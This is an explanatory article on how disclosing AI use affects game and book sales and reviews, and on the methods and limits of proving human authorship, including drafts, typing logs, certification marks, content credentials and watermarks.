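Ross Burton of the data company Game Oracle studied 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, he found that an AI disclosure could reduce the number of reviews a game gets by around 53%, and that those reviews were more negative. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* points out that this doesn't prove players are boycotting these games, since many may never read the disclosure.

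In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz examined 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Games with an AI label were about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which the analyst equates with roughly 3,000 sales.

Neither result isolates the effect of the label. Studios with little money or skill may be more likely to use AI, and their games would probably sell badly anyway. The unlabelled group also contains games whose developers hid their use of AI. In the fragwyz data, 22% of the higher-earning AI games added their label after release, so they made some sales without one. Comparing these games' sales just before and after they were labelled would be a better test, though it would have to allow for the normal decline in sales after launch.

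Reviews show more about what players object to. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews and compared games carrying the AI label with games that use *procedural generation*, an older technique in which rules written by the developer assemble levels or worlds automatically. The table shows the share of reviews that recommended the game.

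| Reviews included | Labelled AI games | Procedural games | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games in early access | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |

The gap is much smaller for paid games, which matter most to a seller. A gap remained after Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for price, early access and playing time, but they couldn't adjust for how good the games were.

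Only 4.7% of reviews of the labelled games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding every review that mentions AI would raise the recommendation rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so open objections to AI account for very little of the gap. The rest could come from weaker games, or from players who disliked the AI material without mentioning it.

Some players give games bad reviews for using AI, on principle. One reviewer called a free game "reasonably fun" but gave it a thumbs-down for its AI art, to discourage other studios from using it.

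Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for AI-related words. They found at least one such word in 24.3% of negative reviews for games labelled as using AI, and in 14.4% for unlabelled games. But their word list included "lazy" and "soulless", which people also use about human work, and the unlabelled group had only 19 games. On their main measure, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

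Games with an AI label can still get mostly positive reviews. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) studied a sample of 86 labelled games in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* and found that the median share of positive reviews was 85.9%. The median for their unlabelled games was 97.8%, but they warn that this group was unusually well received and doesn't allow a fair comparison. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools to game developers.

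The evidence on books is thinner, because nobody outside Amazon can compare sales of books whose authors declared AI use with sales of the rest. Reviewers' accusations of AI use are a rough substitute for those declarations. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, bestsellers that drew accusations ranked no lower than those that didn't. The most-accused book was second in its category and averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews claimed that AI had written it. The comparison leaves out any books that suspicion kept off the bestseller lists.

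### When does concealment pay?

Suppose a book would earn 100 without an AI label and 70 with one, but nothing if the seller were caught hiding the AI use. If the chance of being caught is *p*, hiding it earns 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 70 as long as *p* is below 30%.

More generally, concealing AI use earns the seller more on average than labelling it when the chance of exposure, *p*, is below (*U* − *L*) / *C*. Here *U* is what the book earns unlabelled, *L* is what it earns labelled, and *C* is everything the seller loses if exposed. In the illustrative figures below, the book always earns 100 unlabelled.

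| Situation | Labelled earnings | Loss if exposed | Concealment pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Smaller disclosure penalty | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Exposure also brings a fine of 100 | 70 | 200 | 15% |
| An exposed seller keeps half the earnings | 70 | 50 | 60% |

Better detection raises the chance of exposure but doesn't change these thresholds. In the starting case, a seller who conceals AI use earns 90 on average if the chance of exposure is 10%, but only 60 if it is 40%. A more accurate detector matters only if someone runs it on the book and a store or publisher acts on the result.

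The real chance of exposure is probably low for self-published novels, since AI text is common in them and public accusations are rare. Coral Hart mentions AI only when a platform requires it, as the example predicts. A novelist with a large advance has much more to lose and attracts more scrutiny.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. If the label caused all of Game Oracle's 53% penalty and earnings fell by as much, hiding AI use would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 53%. If earnings fell only by the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found for ratings, the threshold would be 6.2%.

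The example leaves out several things:

- **Timing.** A seller exposed after a year has probably already collected most of the book's income, as in the last row of the table.
- **Other books.** Exposure can damage everything an author has published, but a seller with many pen names can abandon one and carry on.
- **Conscience.** Many writers would disclose AI use even if concealment paid better.
- **False accusations.** The example assumes that only guilty sellers get caught. Heavier sanctions would also do more harm to human writers whom a reader or detector wrongly accuses.

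### The case for labels, and against them

The Authors Guild, some game developers and others who think buyers have a right to know see the penalty as a reason to have labels. If people would pay less for a novel once they knew that AI wrote it, a seller who hides this is profiting from their ignorance.

Supporters of compulsory labels also argue that they would make competition fairer, since human writers and sellers who disclose AI use both lose out to sellers who hide it. A rule that applies to everyone could help both groups if somebody enforces it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews evidence from food, where makers of healthier products are more likely to volunteer nutritional information than makers of unhealthy ones. Compulsory food labels shifted demand and left consumers better off. But testing a novel for AI text is much harder than testing food for sugar.

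Tim Sweeney's complaint about stigma is most persuasive for minor uses of AI. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing even AI proofreading reduced trust, so a writer who admits to an AI grammar check might lose readers over something few of them would mind if they understood it. Berg and colleagues also suggest that mandatory disclosure, which the US Congress has been considering, could spread this bias against AI-assisted creative work.

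More specific labels might reduce the stigma, since the 2024 experiment on essays and stories found that readers cared about what the AI had done. But the news experiment found that a detailed notice reduced trust more than a short one. Specific labels also have to be accurate. One reviewer quoted by Bazzaz and Cooper complained about a game labelled as using AI only for audio: "I can see that there's more than the audio and I hate dishonesty."

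Labels can also lead buyers to trust unlabelled work too much, because, as Bazzaz and Cooper note, some developers probably don't declare their AI use. Suppose 60 of every 100 games contain AI-generated material and 45 of those 60 are labelled. Then 15 of the 55 unlabelled games would still contain AI material, so a player who took a missing label to mean "human-made" would be wrong about 27% of them. The labels would still help, because a game picked at random from all 100 would have a 60% chance of containing AI material.

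## Can a creator prove that a work is human-made?

Some creators try to prove that their work is human-made, because a missing AI label doesn't show that a person made it. They keep drafts, record their typing, put badges on their covers or attach signed records to image files. Each can support a claim of human authorship, but none can prove that AI played no part.

### Drafts, notes and dated messages

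In April 2026, after Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, the children's writers' blog Awfully Big Blog Adventure (2026) advised writers to keep drafts, notebooks and dated posts in case anyone accused them of using AI. In November, Michel (2026) reported that an editor had started getting submissions with notes offering time-stamped drafts as proof of authorship before anybody asked for it.

A dated draft shows what the text looked like on a given date. The date on the writer's own computer is weak evidence, because anyone can change the clock. Emailing the draft to a friend gives better evidence, because the email company also records when it arrives. TimeBinder's *Timestamp Drafts* (2026) advertises a more formal method. The software computes a short code, called a *hash*, from the draft and dates it using a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Changing even one comma produces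 a different hash, so a match shows that this exact draft existed by that date. TimeBinder claims no more than that. The timestamp doesn't show who wrote the draft, so a novel written by a chatbot can get a valid one too.

A reliably dated draft can prove that a work is human-made if it is early enough. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so it can't have written a passage that appears in a draft from 2021. Writers who began their books after that release can't use this proof.

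Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her deals for *Wild Horse Country* despite having eleven drafts and a set of notes. Commenting on her case in November 2026, Friedman argued that such material proves little, because a writer can still use AI during revision. A writer who is stuck could give Claude notes and half-finished chapters, then ask it to repair a plot hole, find a better ending and fix the pacing. The early drafts would be genuine, but AI might have written much of the final text. Good notes even make the chatbot more useful. Friedman therefore sees no point in creating records that a writer wouldn't otherwise keep. She adds that drafts can also count against the writer, as when Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel.

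Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, gives the opposite advice, which is to keep an audit trail from the start. The best argument for this is that drafts can be evidence against AI use even if they can't rule it out. Suppose an editor thinks a suspicious novel is equally likely to be honest work or mostly AI. If 80% of honest writers could produce convincing drafts, but only 20% of dishonest ones could, seeing such drafts should lower the editor's estimate of the chance that the novel is mostly AI from 50% to 20%. If 60% of dishonest writers could produce them too, the estimate should fall only to about 43%. Friedman in effect thinks the second case is closer to the truth, but nobody has measured these rates.

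Drafts are also more informative when someone compares them with the disputed pages. For example, Pangram might label chapter 17 human and chapter 30 AI. If chapter 30 grew from a clumsy half-page over six drafts, the AI label looks less convincing. If it first appears in the ninth draft, complete and polished, the editor can ask the writer how that chapter was written.

Records of the writing process have cleared people accused of using AI. Faitel's *More Human Than Human* describes William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, who got in trouble in 2023 because GPTZero flagged his history exam. He cleared his name with his Google Docs editing history and by showing that the detector also flagged the Book of Genesis. But a novelist has much more time than a student taking an exam to revise with AI in secret. Jamir Nazir, the short-story prizewinner, also had to explain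 in an interview how he worked, which is harder to fake than a folder of files.

Both men had someone willing to examine the evidence. Jerry Falade listed time-stamped drafts and WhatsApp messages after losing his deal, but as SmarterArticles notes, he had no tribunal to take them to and no agreed standard of proof to meet.

### Software that records the writing

Several companies now sell software that records how a text was written. WIRED reported on Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. The companies say their tools variously log typing, keep a revision history, or register a text with a hash and a timestamp.

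A typing log can store the time of every keystroke, deletion and paste. If each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, nobody can change an entry later without being detected, because the entries after it would no longer match. A publisher could then see whether the writer typed a chapter over several sessions or pasted it in all at once. The developer of another tool, WritersLogic, said in a comment on Friedman's website that it records patterns of writing and keeps only a hash of the words, so the log doesn't expose the manuscript.

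However, a writing log can't show where the words came from. Pangram's Max Spero told WIRED that someone could retype a chatbot's text or have a program type it. At 40 words a minute, copying a 90,000-word novel takes about 38 hours, which is not much work for a large advance. A careful cheat could add pauses, typing errors and a few deleted sentences.

Encribe, a word processor in early development, trains AI to recognise the rhythm of real composition. Words Deferred's *Publishers, Authors, and AI Detection* found it "pretty hit or miss" at recognising the reviewer's own typing. The reviewer suspects that all such tools can be fooled.

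Logs can also make honest writers look guilty. A novelist who types up a longhand draft produces much the same log as someone copying from a chatbot. Other writers move between several documents or record voice notes on a phone. Nazir dictates, so his log might show finished paragraphs appearing one after another.

ObraVera's developer concedes that the tool can show who registered a text and when, but not whether AI wrote it. Friedman told WIRED that publishers and agents are unlikely to adopt a system that requires extra money or time.

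Direct supervision would be much more convincing. In evancz's *Old Books and Verified Text*, a programmer living in Denmark describes schools there returning to oral and handwritten exams, where teachers can watch students work. The essay proposes a similar chain of custody for books, from author to publisher to reader. But supervising a novelist as closely as an exam student is impractical, because a novel can take two years to write and an exam lasts only a few hours.

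### Human-made marks

A *human-made mark* is a badge or certificate stating that a person made the work. The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had used it on 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version that month, and *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) counted over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November and had nearly 100 authors by the next morning, according to a post by someone who worked on the scheme, *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026).

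These three marks depend on the author's word. Verify My Writing, a commercial service, instead uses Pangram to give a text a human score from 0 to 100.

| | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Writers' Union of Canada | Verify My Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as human | People wrote all but a trifling amount of the text | The author didn't produce the work with generative AI | The text is the author's own intellectual creation | A score of at least 95 |
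| AI uses allowed | Word-level corrections, an index, very general brainstorming | Spelling, grammar, research, brainstorming | The same, plus outlining | Any that leave the score high enough |
| Cost | Free for members, $10 a title for others | Open to members only | Open to members only | Paid service |
| Check | The author's identity, but not the text | Signed declaration | Legal declaration | AI detector |
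| If the claim is false | Breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud | – | – | – |

The Guild's terms come from the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, the British terms from Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, and the Canadian terms from the Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*. The British and Canadian declarations presumably also expose a dishonest author to legal action.

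The label "Human Authored" can mean different things in different countries. In the United States, the Authors Guild originally allowed brainstorming and outlining with AI. Authors objected that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity, and the Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. The Guild now considers it against the spirit of the mark to develop characters or plot with AI, even if no AI text ends up in the book. The Canadian scheme still accepts outlining, so a Canadian who wrote every sentence from an AI outline might qualify for the badge, while an American who did the same shouldn't use it.

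Buyers can at least see these marks before they pay, unlike the answers authors give Amazon. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* allow the logo on the front or back cover and in a store's description of the book. Buyers can also look up the title in a public database. A third party checks the author's identity document, but nobody checks the manuscript for AI text, so Literary Hub's report that authors submit their *work* for third-party verification is misleading.

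Some works are certified through their publishers. The Authors Guild announced that it planned to let approved publishers license its mark for batches of titles at a discount. Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored* (2026) mentions that a British start-up, Books by People, began an "Organic Literature Certification" with a group of independent publishers. A publisher can vouch for its own procedures, but it may still depend on what its authors and artists tell it, as Tor did with the Ilona Andrews cover.

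Belgium's publishers' association is considering an "AI-free" label. *Articles of Faith* (Avis, 2026) reports that the association admits checking would be difficult and is especially worried about self-published books, which no publisher has vetted. The label does not yet have a settled definition, price or penalty to compare with those of the other labels.

### Marks backed by contracts and marks backed by detectors

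The Guild's mark relies on contract and trademark law. The Guild owns the logo, and to use it an author must sign a licence promising that the text is human-written. Anyone who uses the logo without a licence infringes the trademark, and a licensed author who lies also breaks the contract. To deter scammers, the Guild verifies identities, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year and gives each title its own number.

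A badge that relies on the creator's word can cover things that a detector can't see, such as a plot taken from a chatbot, but somebody has to discover any lie. In *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, the novelist Andrea Bartz says such badges lack effective enforcement, because in theory *Shy Girl* could have carried one.

The Guild replies that publishing contracts already rely on authors' promises, and that nobody calls those a mere honour system. The legal point is fair, but this reliance on promises left publishers exposed in 2026. Friedman calls certification without independent verification "not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't fully honest. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, she guesses that 25–50% of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

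Enforcement is also expensive. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Friedman that a lawsuit costs at least six figures. Members registered the first 5,000 titles for free, and even at $10 each, those titles would have brought in only $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one case. The Guild can instead send a warning letter or ask Amazon to remove the book, which costs less. The legal penalties are real, but they may not deter a small-time seller much.

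A mark backed by a detector doesn't depend on the author's honesty, and it can stop a careless cheat from getting a badge. But it certifies only how the software scores the finished prose. In one experiment, Pangram missed nearly all the extracts from models fine-tuned to imitate a particular author, so a writer could get a badge for such text. A human writer with unusual prose might be refused. A minimum score of 95 may also let through a few AI-written pages, which could be more than the Guild's "trifling" amount.

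It also matters who owns the tester. According to Avis, the trade publication Press Gazette has put a human-made badge on its articles and believes it is the first news outlet to pass an independent check. The certificate came from Made By Humans, a detection tool that Press Gazette half-owns. Press Gazette disclosed this, but the check wasn't independent in any ordinary sense.

A stronger mark could combine both methods. Authors would sign the licence, the Guild would run a good detector on a random sample of books, and anyone flagged could appeal with drafts and an interview. Rasenberger told Friedman in March 2026 that no detector was accurate enough for the Guild's purposes, but that the Guild would use one if that changed. The best detectors now make so few mistakes on ordinary English prose that random checks look practical, provided that a flag leads to an investigation and is not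 treated as proof.

Friedman knows of no study showing that a certification mark makes a book more valuable to buyers. Her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, would welcome an "entirely human authored" signal, but only if it meant more than that the author had "passed the captcha".

### Content credentials and watermarks

Visual artists have two other kinds of record, though one identifies AI work rather than human work. *Content credentials* are signed records attached to a file, usually an image, sound or video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for them.

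When a painting program exports a picture, it can write a record stating which program made the file, when, and whether the artist used an AI tool. The program adds a hash of the picture and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, and recompute the hash to see whether the picture has changed since. If another program edits the file, it can add its own signed entry and keep the old ones, so an art director can read the file's history.

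The signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that its statements are true. An artist could copy an AI image by hand, and the program would correctly record a painting made without its AI tools. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of an AI-generated print.

Credentials are easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many websites and older programs discard them when they resize or convert an image. Some systems keep a copy of the record online and use an invisible mark or a visual fingerprint to find it, but this works only if the creator and the viewer both use such a system.

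A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output. In an image, the pattern is made of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but the generator's own checking software can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot. Heavy cropping or repainting may weaken it, and another AI model may erase it by redrawing the picture.

Text watermarks influence a model's choice of words. In one published design, a secret key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at every step, and the model favours the green ones. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, a checker with the key will find about 140, almost six standard deviations above the expected number and practically impossible by chance. If someone then rewrites the passage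 and the count falls to 110, little evidence remains, because ordinary text would reach that count roughly one time in ten. Translation or thorough paraphrasing can have the same effect.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular generator processed the file, but it may not show how much of the work it did. An illustrator who paints a cover by hand and then uses an AI editor to tidy up the background might end up with a watermark across the whole picture.

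If a file has neither credentials nor a watermark, the buyer has learned almost nothing about whether a person made the work. Many human artists use programs that don't create credentials, or send flattened copies that have lost them. Many AI models add no watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can turn its watermark off. Dishonest sellers have the most reason to remove both. An art director shouldn't count missing credentials against an artist, or treat a missing watermark as proof of human work. The artist's layered files would be more useful.

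### Who should have to prove it?

Preparing to answer an accusation of AI use takes a lot of work. In *Novels, AI and “Evidence”*, Trainer (2026), a lawyer and novelist, wonders whether authors must now save every day's edits, highlight the changes between drafts and file their editors' notes. Someone who writes on paper and throws the drafts away may have the least evidence, even if they used no AI.

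Suspicion also changes how people write. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI* describes writers adding typing errors and slang to sound human. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) reports cutting sentences from an essay after Substack's detector flagged it. The shorter version scored 67% AI, but months later the same text scored 100% human. Bartz's 2027 novel, *Delete Your Account*, contains chatbot conversations that she wrote to imitate AI, and she fears that a detector will flag them.

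The Authors Guild opposes making writers use proof-of-authorship tools. Rasenberger told WIRED that asking writers for extra evidence that they wrote their own work is an unreasonable burden, and that the Guild has heard of several people whose own writing a detector had flagged. She also warned authors against accusing one another lightly. The burden is unreasonable partly because writers can't document that they didn't use AI. Even a complete record of work on one laptop doesn't rule out AI use on a phone, on another laptop or through a friend's ChatGPT account, while an accuser needs only a screenshot. As Wall says of *Shy Girl*, a cancellation looks like confirmation of guilt when it may only reflect doubt.

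The burden of proof may also fall unequally. Like Falade, the romance novelist Riley contrasts recent cases with authors who speak openly about using AI. She observes that nobody publicly demanded years of drafts and notebooks from those authors, though they also had less to prove.

A court could test the evidence on both sides, but Friedman notes that cases are slow and expensive, and that an author who sued would face a "bruising" search through private files. Fortune (2026) reports that she would prefer to judge writers by "output, not process". That would spare writers the paperwork, but it wouldn't help readers who care whether a person wrote the book.

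Publishers have a legitimate reason to ask questions, since they are buying the rights to a text and may have to defend it. Asking a contracted author how they produced a flagged chapter is very different from requiring every novelist to provide a typing log. Friedman suggests that the publisher say it sees signs of AI and ask how the author used it. This gives the author something definite to answer, but it assumes that the detector is right, and a fairer question would allow that it may be wrong.

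Even voluntary proof can put pressure on people who don't have it. Suppose 80 of 100 manuscripts are human-written and 20 are AI-written. If nobody supplies records of their writing process, each manuscript has a 20% chance of being AI-written. If 60 of the human writers supply convincing records and nobody else does, half of the remaining 40 manuscripts are AI-written. The other 20 human writers have done nothing differently, but an editor now has more reason to doubt them.

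The Guild's own mark could have the same effect in a bookshop. One author, quoted by Friedman, asked whether shoppers would assume that AI had written any book without the mark. The Guild agrees that labeling AI-generated books would be better, but says it created the mark because its members wanted one while no law or store required such labels.
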